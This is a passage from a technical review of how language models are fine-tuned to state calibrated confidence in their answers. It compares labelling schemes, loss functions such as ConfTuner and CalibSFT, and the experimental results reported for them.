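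A cheaper alternative is to read the model's probabilities directly. If "Sydney" were a single token with probability 0.8, its expected share of the samples would also be 80%, and there would be no need to draw any. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, interrupted reasoning models partway through a problem, had them commit to an answer, and used the geometric mean of its token probabilities as the label:

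$$c = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big).$$

For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, although the model would produce that exact answer only 36% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues used these labels to shorten reasoning and don't treat them as calibrated probabilities. Training on them reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 25% at matched accuracy.

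All these labels have the same weakness as the Sydney example, because they reward consistency whether or not the answer is true. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong greedy answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Such an answer has an agreement label of 100%.

One study tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but they repeated the same wrong answer across samples about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. Labels based on agreement between samples would therefore mark a larger share of a large model's mistakes as certain.

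Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much the samples differ in meaning. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for separating right answers from inconsistent mistakes, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for separating right answers from self-consistent mistakes. The drop is largely due to how they selected the self-consistent mistakes, which were the ones whose samples don't differ, so their finding about model size is more informative.

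Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent mistakes on some questions, and Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. Comparing answers across models might therefore give better labels than sampling one model, but the labels would no longer measure the model's own uncertainty.

### Uncertainty Distillation

If agreement is informative but on the wrong scale, a set of graded questions can correct the scale. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) built a complete training method on this idea. An earlier version, the 2024 workshop paper *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, reported preliminary experiments on a small model.

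The method starts with a calibration set of questions that have known answers and were not in the model's training data. The model answers each question N times. A program merges answers with the same meaning and computes the agreement f for each distinct answer, so the question about Australia contributes two entries, "Sydney" (0.8, wrong) and "Canberra" (0.2, right).

Hager and colleagues then fit a map c from agreement to probability by isotonic regression. This finds the function that minimises

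$$\sum_i \big(c(f_i) - z_i\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to } c(f) \le c(f') \text{ whenever } f \le f',$$

where z_i is 1 if answer i was right and 0 if it was wrong. The map can take any shape as long as it never goes down. In the Sydney example it would turn 80% into 65% and 20% into 15%.

The mapped probability falls into one of five equal bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Each fine-tuning example contains a question, a sampled answer with its reasoning, and the words for the bin. Hager and colleagues always include the correct answer if the model produced it and, in their main experiments, at most one wrong answer per question. For the question about Australia's capital, the training set would contain "Canberra" with very low confidence and perhaps "Sydney" with high confidence. Although the labels are sensible on average, these would teach the model to have very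 low confidence in the correct answer.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, with 20,000 calibration questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and SocialIQA (which asks about social situations), and 100 samples per question. The table compares the trained models with untrained models prompted to state their confidence, and with semantic clustering, which measures the spread of meanings among 20 samples at test time.

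| Model and test | AUROC, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, clustering | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.646 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 68.5% |

The trained models were best at ranking their answers by likely correctness in all four cases, using a single answer per question. When the trained Llama-3B reported high or very high confidence on SocialIQA, it was right 83.3% of the time. The untrained model's stated confidence had almost no relation to its accuracy on that test. It was right on 68.4% of the answers it put in the lowest confidence category and 65.1% of those in the highest.

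Hager and colleagues report no notable drop in accuracy, but the trained models were less accurate than the prompted ones in every case, by 8 points for Llama-3B on MMLU. The comparison depends on the prompt, however. With the prompt used for sampling, the trained models were more accurate than the untrained ones on MMLU and less accurate on SocialIQA.

The evidence for calibration is weaker than the evidence for ranking. The five verbal categories have no exact numerical values, so Hager and colleagues plot the accuracy within each category instead of reporting expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy generally rises with stated confidence.

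Llama-3B's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.784 with the map and 0.680 without it. This is a little surprising, because a map that never decreases can't reverse the order of two answers. The improvement probably comes from the binning. If the model agrees with itself on nearly everything, most raw agreement scores land in the top bin, and the map spreads them over several bins. The map made almost no difference for two smaller models whose agreement was already well calibrated.

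The calibration questions also have to be new to the model. Hager and colleagues tested this with FLAN-T5, an older Google model that had trained on the questions, and Instruct-T5, a similar model that had not. On Instruct-T5, their method had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for a baseline that used token probabilities. On FLAN-T5, their method had an AUROC of 0.873, or 0.883 without the map, and the baseline had 0.892. A map fitted to questions whose answers the model has seen shows how reliable agreement is on those questions, and its reliability on new ones may differ. Developers who start from someone else's model often can't check which questions it has seen.

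Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a similar map with a different measure of spread. They convert each sampled answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and build a matrix of the similarities between answers. The entropy of the normalised matrix's eigenvalues,

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i,$$

is their measure of uncertainty. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" had completely unrelated embeddings, the eigenvalues would be 0.8 and 0.2 and S would again be 0.50. Because both are Australian cities, their embeddings would overlap and S would be lower. Platt scaling then turns S into a probability of error by fitting two numbers, A and B, to held-out graded answers:

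$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(AS+B)}}.$$

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these targets by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, so the result is only indirect evidence of what the labels would do in SFT. On trivia and search-engine questions, ECE was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model they trained on right/wrong grades. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which neither model trained on, ECE was 3.2%, compared with 33.3%. The two models ranked answers about equally well in both cases, so the mapped targets seem to have improved the scale of the stated numbers but not their ordering. The models' rewards also differed, one using absolute error and the other squared error, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

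Labels can also come from a probe on the model's activations, as in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026).

### Sampling noise and grading errors

A rate estimated from a few samples is imprecise. If the true rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from N independent samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

When a confidence label is the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, its standard error depends on the number of samples. For a question the model gets right 50% of the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 points with 100. For one it gets right 20% of the time, the figures are 13 and 4 points. Among questions of this second kind, ten samples would give a label of 0% to about one in nine and a label of 40% or more to about one in eight.

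This noise does limited harm if the label is the raw success rate. Wang and colleagues show that the label's expected value is the true rate for any number of samples, and that more samples only reduce the variance. Errors above and below the true rate can therefore cancel out over many similar questions. With a fixed budget, ten samples on each of 10,000 questions may be better than 100 on each of 1,000.

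*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that uses a threshold to label questions. It takes five samples per question and adds an "I don't know" marker to the training answer if all five are wrong. A model that gets a question right 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of missing it five times in a row, so many questions that the model sometimes answers correctly would get the same label as questions it can never answer.

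Sampling temperature, which controls how random sampling is, systematically affects agreement labels because lowering it concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" were single tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, "Sydney" would have a probability of about 0.88 at temperature 0.7 and 0.94 at 0.5. Jenane and colleagues used a temperature of 1, R-Tuning-U used 0.7, and Tan and colleagues used 0.5, so their unmapped agreement labels are not on the same scale. A map fitted with the same temperature and number of samples as the labels corrects for both choices on average.

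Grading mistakes can change the labels even more. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares three automatic graders with one human annotator on 500 answers from each of two datasets. Exact string matching agreed with the annotator on 63% and 71% of answers. ROUGE, which measures overlapping words, agreed on 82% and 84%, and a language model judge agreed on 93% and 94%.

The choice of grader changed the label distribution for Llama 3.2-3B on SciQ, a set of science questions. With exact matching, 40% of the questions had a success rate of zero and 18% had a perfect one. When the model judge graded the same samples, those shares were 14% and 41%. The difference came entirely from how strictly each grader treated wording.

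These errors carried over into the trained models. The model trained on exact-match labels added "I don't know" to 19.0% of its correct SciQ answers, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the judge's labels. A model trained as in R-Tuning, with a single answer per question, did so on 44.4%. The same judge scored the final test, which favours the labels it had helped to make, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. Sampling more answers can't correct for a grader that rejects correct ones because of their wording.

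### Labels that go out of date

All these labels describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes the model. If training raises its accuracy on a set of questions from 50% to 60%, labels that were perfectly calibrated beforehand become 10 points too low on average.

Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of change with a trial run. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the questions it already knew best, then tested it again on MMLU. The probability it gave the correct option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had initially been below 0.5. That figure includes small increases, and random changes would have raised the probability on about half of the questions, so it doesn't mean that the model learned the answers to 69% of them. It does show that an "I don't know" label can become less appropriate even when the fine-tuning data contains no new facts. Zhu and colleagues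 therefore remove questions that improve in the trial run from the "I don't know" set before the real training.

Success rates recorded before training become more outdated when the same training is meant to make the model more capable. In the distillation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to about 80% under the procedure that left it 3.3 points underconfident. Success rates recorded at the start would have been roughly 50 points too low by the end. Zhang and colleagues instead computed them from fresh samples throughout training.

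Hosseini and colleagues also renew their labels in each of up to eight rounds, using a new group of problems each time. This takes little compute because each label needs only one short answer from the model. Methods that rely on many samples would have to repeat the step that uses the most compute. Hager and colleagues used 350 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s to sample answers for SocialIQA, while fine-tuning a model took three hours on two A100s.

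## What the training loss makes the model say

The confidence a trained model states depends on the loss as well as the labels. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss. If each label is the grade of a single answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong), this loss can train a model to write 100% after answers that are right only 70% of the time.

### How cross-entropy scores a number

Suppose the label is 70% and "70" is one token. The loss on that token is −log q₇₀, where q₇₀ is the probability the model gives to "70". The loss doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability goes. A model that puts 60% on "70" and 40% on "71" has the same loss as one that puts 60% on "70" and 40% on "5", though the second will often write a number far too low. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), which fine-tunes models to score images, gives a similar example in which the target is 2 and answers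 of 1 and 9 have equal loss.

Some models split numbers into digits. If the label is 70, an answer of "79" then gets the first digit right, while "69" gets neither right, although 69 is much closer to 70.

The confidence is also a small part of most replies. If three of a reply's 1,000 tokens state the confidence, they contribute 0.3% of the terms in the average loss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems twice, once with the usual average over all tokens and once with separate, equally weighted averages for the solution and the confidence. Separate averages raised AUROC from 0.617 to 0.767 and lowered ECE from 0.277 to 0.169. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) applies cross-entropy only to the confidence tokens, using success rates as labels.

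### What the model converges to

Consider a set of training examples that look alike to the model, and let r_i be the share of them with label i. If the model gives token i probability q_i, its average loss is

$$-\sum_i r_i \log q_i = -\sum_i r_i \log r_i + \sum_i r_i \log \frac{r_i}{q_i}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q_i = r_i for every token. Cross-entropy therefore trains the model to reproduce the distribution of labels. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this result to explain why fine-tuning tends to give calibrated token probabilities, but the number the model writes can still be badly calibrated.

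If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and each training example is labeled with the grade of a single answer, 70% of the examples for that question have the label "100" and 30% have "0". The model learns to give the two labels those same probabilities, so under greedy decoding it always writes "100". If the label is the exact success rate, every example has the label "70", and the model learns to write "70".

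Suppose that the stated confidence is independent of whether the particular answer is right. The expected Brier scores are then:

- **Always writing 100:** 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.
- **Sampling "100" or "0":** 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- **Always writing 70:** 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Sampling is the worst of the three because the model sometimes writes 0 after a right answer as well as 100 after a wrong one. For any success rate p, sampling gives a Brier score of 2p(1 − p), twice the score from stating p.

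Sampling noise in the success-rate labels changes this only a little. If each label comes from K independent attempts and the model learns the resulting distribution, sampling a confidence from it gives an expected score of

$$p(1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For p = 0.7 and ten attempts, this is 0.231, only slightly worse than 0.21. With a single grade (K = 1), it is 0.42 again. Greedy decoding would do better with the ten-attempt labels, because the most common label is 70.

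A model trained on success rates can still state the wrong number if it confuses different kinds of question. Suppose it can't distinguish the 60% of questions it always gets right from the 40% it gets right a quarter of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but the most common label is 100, so it writes 100 under greedy decoding.

### When the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

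The calculation above disadvantages single grades by assuming that the model can't recognise its own mistakes. If it could, success-rate labels would limit it, as group accuracy labels limited GPT-3, by training it to write the same number after right and wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues use averaged labels. For a question the model answers correctly 70% of the time, a right answer gets a label of 85 and a wrong one gets 35. The table shows the expected Brier score at each extreme under greedy decoding.

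| Labels for a 70% question | Model can't recognise its mistakes | Model recognises all its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade (100 or 0) | 0.300 | 0 |
| Success rate (70) | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Average of the two (85 or 35) | 0.233 | 0.053 |

The averaged label helps a lot if the model can recognise its mistakes and does little harm otherwise. Real models can partly recognise their mistakes, so the averaged label is a sensible compromise.

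Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with cross-entropy on each of the three labels. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, single grades gave a mean Brier score of 0.325 and a mean AUROC of 0.681. Success rates gave 0.199 and 0.733, and the average gave 0.177 and 0.797. The original model scored 0.332 and 0.719, so training on single grades barely improved the Brier score and lowered the AUROC.

The Brier scores are in the order the analysis predicts for a model that recognises some of its mistakes, but the test put single grades at an unusual disadvantage. The training set contained one right and one wrong answer to each question, whatever the question's success rate. Half of the single-grade labels for every question were therefore 100 and half were 0, so they didn't show which questions were harder, as labels for randomly chosen answers would have done.

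### Reading off the average

A model trained on single grades can still have useful probabilities behind the number it writes. Instead of taking the most probable token, a program can compute the average confidence

$$\bar c = \sum_i q_i c_i,$$

where c_i is the confidence that token i stands for. With 70% of the probability on "100" and 30% on "0", the average is 70%.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tried averaging with Qwen3-32B, without fine-tuning it. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the model wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half the time it wrote 95%. Averaging produced 630 different values, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the written numbers and 28.1% with the averages.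 Across four classification datasets, averaging raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, and barely changed ECE (0.235 to 0.234).

Qwen3-32B writes two-digit numbers as two tokens, so Merdjanovska and colleagues added the expected tens digit to the expected units digit. This is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit. An exact average would require running the model again for each possible tens digit.

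Wang and colleagues also found modest changes when they applied averaging to models trained by reinforcement learning. In one comparison on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.877, but ECE worsened from 0.086 to 0.101. Neither group tried averaging on a model fine-tuned with single-grade labels, where it should help most according to the arithmetic.

The main drawback of averaging is that it needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial APIs don't return. A person who reads only the reply still sees "100%".

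### Building distance into the loss

Another approach is to train with a loss that depends on how far a number is from its target. One version of the number-token loss squares the difference between the label and the average number:

$$\left(c_{\text{label}} - \sum_i q_i c_i\right)^2.$$

*REAL* (2026) describes regression-aware fine-tuning, which combines a similar squared error with ordinary cross-entropy. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict households' economic behaviour. On this test, adding a number-token loss improved predictions of numbers and probabilities and required about 1% more computation. These probabilities were about households, not the model's own answers.

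One problem with squaring the error of the average, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) mentions, is that more than one distribution can reach the minimum loss. For the label 70, a model has zero loss if it puts all its probability on "70". It also has zero loss if it puts half on "40" and half on "100", because the average is still 70, even though the model would never write "70".

*HouseholdBench* uses a version of the loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which for a single label is the average absolute distance from that label. This removes the ambiguity. But with single grades, the loss would again be lowest at a stated confidence of 100 for a question the model answers correctly 70% of the time, because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule.

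### ConfTuner's loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use squared distance but take the average over the errors instead of over the numbers. They first define a set of confidence tokens 0, 1, …, N, where token i stands for the probability i/N. If f_i is the model's raw score for token i, the softmax converts the scores into probabilities over this set alone:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{f_j}}.$$

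The model answers a question once, and a grader sets y to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from q.

To see what minimises it, let η be the true probability that the answer is right. The expected squared error of token i is (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η), so the expected loss is

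$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(q,Y)] = \eta(1-\eta)+\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(\frac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2.$$

Only the sum depends on the model. It is a weighted average of squared distances from η, and a weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest value. The minimum therefore puts all the probability on the token nearest η. (If two tokens are equally near, any split between them is equally good.)

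For the 70% question, putting 70% of the probability on "100" and 30% on "0" gives an expected loss of 0.42, while putting all of it on "70" gives 0.21. ConfTuner can use the same single grades that produce the first distribution under cross-entropy. It still needs an answer key or some other grader, but it needs only one graded answer per question and no estimate of the success rate.

The difference from the number-token loss is clear if m is the average confidence under q. The tokenized Brier score can then be written as

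$$\ell(q,y)=(y-m)^2+\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{i}{N}-m\right)^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the average, and the second penalises spread, which rules out solutions like putting half the probability on "40" and half on "100".

### Results on HotpotQA

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require combining several facts. The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100% for Llama and from 0 to 9 for Qwen and Ministral. In theory, the coarser scale barely affects the expected Brier score. For example, the nearest level to 70% is 6/9, or 66.7%, which adds only 0.001.

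| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.791 |

ConfTuner had lower ECE than SaySelf and LACIE, the two other training methods that Li and colleagues tested on the same models. LACIE trains on preferences between confident and unconfident responses. The better of SaySelf and LACIE had an ECE of 0.295 on Llama, 0.540 on Qwen and 0.554 on Ministral.

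Most of Llama's improvement was in its overall level of confidence. The trained model got 33% of the questions right, so stating 33% confidence every time would also have given an ECE of about zero. Llama's AUROC rose by only 0.05. Ministral's improvement is more impressive because its confidence went from nearly useless for ranking answers to quite informative.

Qwen remained very overconfident, and the paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the loss gives weak gradients when a model starts with almost all its probability on one number. The gradient with respect to the raw score of token i is

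$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_i}=q_i\left[\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2-\ell\right],$$

so a token with very little probability gets very little push. Wang and colleagues derive the same relationship for reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. Suppose a model puts 99% on "90" and 1% on "30", and its answer is wrong. The gradient for "30" is about −0.007. Cross-entropy with the label "30" would give −0.99, roughly 140 times as large.

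This can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral's confidence also started high and uninformative but improved a lot. Ministral's learning rate was three times Qwen's, which may have helped.

A separate experiment suggests that Qwen models can do better with more data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* applied ConfTuner's Qwen recipe to the newer Qwen3-14B, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.048, and AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.913. Training with cross-entropy on success-rate labels gave an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.878. ConfTuner did better with less information per question, but this was a single run, and the two methods started from different versions of the model.

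The same experiment suggests that good labels can make up for a loss that ignores distance. Training with cross-entropy on labels from a probe of the model's activations gave an ECE of 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.928, both better than ConfTuner's.

ConfTuner also made this reasoning model's stated confidence less consistent within a reply. In about 22% of its replies, the model stated a confidence both during its reasoning and at the end. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of those replies, compared with 0.5% before training. In one typical reply, the model put its confidence at "around 60%" while reasoning and then gave a final figure of 20. The loss applies only to the final number, so it does nothing to keep the two consistent.

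### Cost and ablations

Li and colleagues trained models with ConfTuner on 2,000 questions, each with one graded answer. Training took four minutes on four Nvidia A40 GPUs. LACIE used 100,000 sampled answers and took 26 minutes, while SaySelf used nine million and took two hours. In tests with 500 to 10,000 examples, ConfTuner already performed well with 2,000.

They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Llama on HotpotQA:

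| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.041 | 0.738 |
| Without the extra cross-entropy term | 0.072 | 0.704 |
| Scale of 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100% | 0.061 | 0.725 |
| Confidence before the answer | 0.069 | 0.726 |
| Separate classifier, random start | 0.087 | 0.682 |
| Separate classifier, starting from Llama's output layer | 0.058 | 0.736 |

The extra term is ordinary cross-entropy on the reply. Without it, Llama sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself. Adding the term raised Ministral's ECE from 0.103 to 0.180 and had mixed results for Qwen. The main results use whichever version had the lower HotpotQA ECE for each model, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works.

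The classifier in the last row reads Llama's final internal state and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, yet it ranks answers almost as well as the fully trained model. Most of the information that ConfTuner uses was therefore already in Llama before fine-tuning, as Miao and Ungar's probe results would suggest.

None of these tests replaces the tokenized Brier score with cross-entropy on the same graded answers. That comparison would show most directly how much of the improvement comes from the new loss.

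### What the proof leaves open

The proof finds the best distribution q for a known probability η, assuming the model can produce any q for each question. Training uses a finite set of answers, each either right or wrong. The model could get zero loss on that set by memorising which answers were right and writing 100 for those and 0 for the rest, but this would be little help on new questions. Short training with a small LoRA correction makes such memorising less likely but doesn't rule it out.

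Under greedy decoding, the true probability of a correct answer to each question is 0 or 1, so a confidence of 70% makes sense only across a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. A limited model may group easy and hard questions together. The loss will then favour a confidence that matches the group's overall accuracy but is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

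The proof also does not guarantee that training will reach the minimum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration depends partly on data quality, model architecture and optimisation, and Qwen's ECE of 0.421 shows that practice can fall well short of the theory.

The expected loss is an average over the training distribution, so a model can minimise it on HotpotQA and still be badly calibrated on other datasets. Li and colleagues tested the trained Llama on four other datasets, and on three of them its ECE was more than three times as high as on HotpotQA.

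## Which answers to train on, and the effect on accuracy

A training example for stated confidence usually contains an answer a as well as a confidence label c, and its loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(a, c \mid x) = -\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, a).$$

Training on an answer followed by a confidence level teaches the model what confidence to state after that answer, but also makes the model more likely to give it. A wrong answer labeled with low confidence, such as "Sydney, 20%", therefore teaches the model to doubt "Sydney" but also to give that answer more often. Leaving out wrong answers avoids this problem, but the model may then see few examples of low confidence, because most low labels come from questions it gets wrong.

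Hager and colleagues measured this tradeoff on Instruct-T5 and FLAN-T5 by varying how many wrong answers they added to the training set.

| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5 AUROC | Instruct-T5 accuracy | FLAN-T5 AUROC | FLAN-T5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

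Instruct-T5 became slightly better at ranking its answers but much less accurate. FLAN-T5, which had already trained on these questions, hardly changed. Even when trained on no wrong answers, Instruct-T5 had an AUROC of 0.723, because this method also gives low confidence labels to right answers that the model rarely produces. The training data needs a range of labels, and including wrong answers is only one way to get it.

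### A filter that removed the low labels

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an April 2026 experiment by Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, in which removing wrong answers left almost no low confidence labels. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with a confidence label based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

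The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on its mistakes. (SaySelf similarly drops questions for which no sample was correct.) But Gemma had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times, which left only 308 in between. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 with the lowest label. Of the 1,107 that remained, 87% had the label 95%, so a model could get a low training loss by writing 95% every time, which is almost exactly what the trained model did.

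| Training set | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of answers at near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Most common answer right | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The experiment had failed by its registered criteria. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions with the same settings, and AUROC rose to 0.774. As a control, Cacioli shuffled the labels among the questions, which kept the same answers and mix of labels but removed the connection between them. The model trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on having the right label for each question.

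The result without the filter is exploratory, because Cacioli removed the filter after seeing why the first attempt failed, and tested the change on one model with one random seed. A paired comparison in the paper also gives a gain of 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), smaller than the 0.220 difference between the two AUROCs. Still, the gain is large and the reason for the first failure is clear, so a training set probably does need low labels.

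Of 1,000 test answers, the trained model gave 494 a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. Cross-entropy training and greedy decoding should produce this split when 85% of the labels are at the two ends of the scale. The model was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, so it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both confidences were too extreme. Replacing them with 22% and 77% would lower the Brier score from about 0.206 to 0.175 and leave AUROC unchanged.

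Cacioli presents the training as a way to compress the information in ten samples into one reply, and compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples. The 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key. A user who sampled ten answers could measure only their agreement, so 0.999 isn't a realistic target. A better comparison is the entropy of the original model's first-token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.701.

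The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. Training on wrong answers can't be the main cause, because accuracy fell just as far when the filter left only right answers in the training set. Three passes over a small training set may have caused the fall, but Cacioli didn't test this. The fall also complicates the AUROC comparison, because the trained model was rating a different set of answers, which may have been easier to sort into right and wrong. Cacioli suggests training a model to repeat the original model's greedy answer word for word and add only a confidence.

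On MMLU, which was not in the training set, accuracy seemed to rise from 54.2% to 77.4% after training on correct labels, compared with 56.1% after training on shuffled labels. Cacioli attributes the gain to the correct labels but says that it needs replication. The accuracies are hard to compare because the three models wrote their answers differently. The original wrote "Answer: C", the model trained on correct labels wrote a lower-case letter and the text of the option, and the model trained on shuffled labels mostly wrote long explanations. Cacioli's parsing programs could extract an answer from all 498 of the original model's replies, 470 from the model trained on correct labels, and only 66 from the model trained on shuffled labels.

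The reported accuracies match counts over only the readable replies (364 of 470 and 37 of 66). If every unreadable reply counted as wrong, the model trained with correct labels would still score 73.1%, so missing answers don't explain its gain over the original model. The control provides much weaker evidence, because its 66 readable replies are a poor guide to the other 432. The gain may have come from the new answer format rather than the confidence labels.

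### CalibSFT's mixed labels and equal sampling

CalibSFT, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps wrong answers in the training set but treats them differently from right ones. Its label combines the question's success rate q with the grade z of the individual answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) z.$$

With λ = 0.5 and a success rate of 70% on a question, right answers get the label 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. The average label is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, which equals the success rate. The labels therefore still reflect how hard the question is, while also separating right answers from wrong ones.

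A weight of λ = 0.5 is also the highest that keeps every right answer's label above every wrong answer's. With λ = 0.75, a right answer to a question the model solves 10% of the time is labeled 0.325, while a wrong answer to one it solves 90% of the time is labeled 0.675. With λ = 0.5, the two labels are 0.55 and 0.45. In tests on eight mathematics benchmarks, λ = 0.5 gave an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.780 for λ = 0.25 and 0.759 for λ = 0.75.

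Wang and colleagues also tried other sources of labels on the same answers. Labels from the model's token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.747 and a Brier score of 0.242, and labels from a language model judge gave 0.711 and 0.323. The mixed label's Brier score was lower than either, at 0.177.

For the full training set, they sampled 50 answers to each of 36,915 mathematics problems, about 1.85 million in all. Because 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, a random selection would have contained mostly extreme labels, much as Cacioli's training set did. They therefore drew the same number of answers for each label value. With 50 samples per problem and λ = 0.5, a right answer can have any of 50 labels from 0.51 to 1.00, and a wrong answer any of 50 from 0.00 to 0.49. The rarest label had 349 usable answers, so they drew 349 for each of the 100 labels. This gave 34,900 examples, half of them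 wrong answers.

With equal sampling, the average label for a question no longer has to equal the model's success rate on it, and the average label over the whole training set is 0.50 however accurate the model is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about the labels applies only before this step, and they tested the effect of equal sampling separately. On mathematics, it lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.142 but made the Brier score slightly worse (from 0.166 to 0.173), along with AUROC (from 0.817 to 0.799).

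The clear benefit of equal sampling was more varied confidences. It reduced the share of the trained model's confidences at the extremes from 76% to 14%. By a measure based on entropy, it increased the variety from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about 30. Wang and colleagues wanted this variety mainly for the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Learning from a wrong answer without copying it

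CalibSFT's loss includes the confidence after every answer but the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{solution, right answers}} + \beta\,L_{\text{confidence, all answers}},$$

with β = 0.5. Each L is an average over its own tokens. When an answer is wrong, the model still reads the solution as input, but those tokens are masked, meaning that the loss leaves them out. This removes the term −log p(a | x) and keeps −log p(c | x, a), so the model can learn to write 35% after a faulty solution without learning to produce the solution.

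Wang and colleagues compared this design with several alternatives, training Qwen3-8B on each. The scores are averages over the eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Solutions in the loss | Confidences in the loss | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
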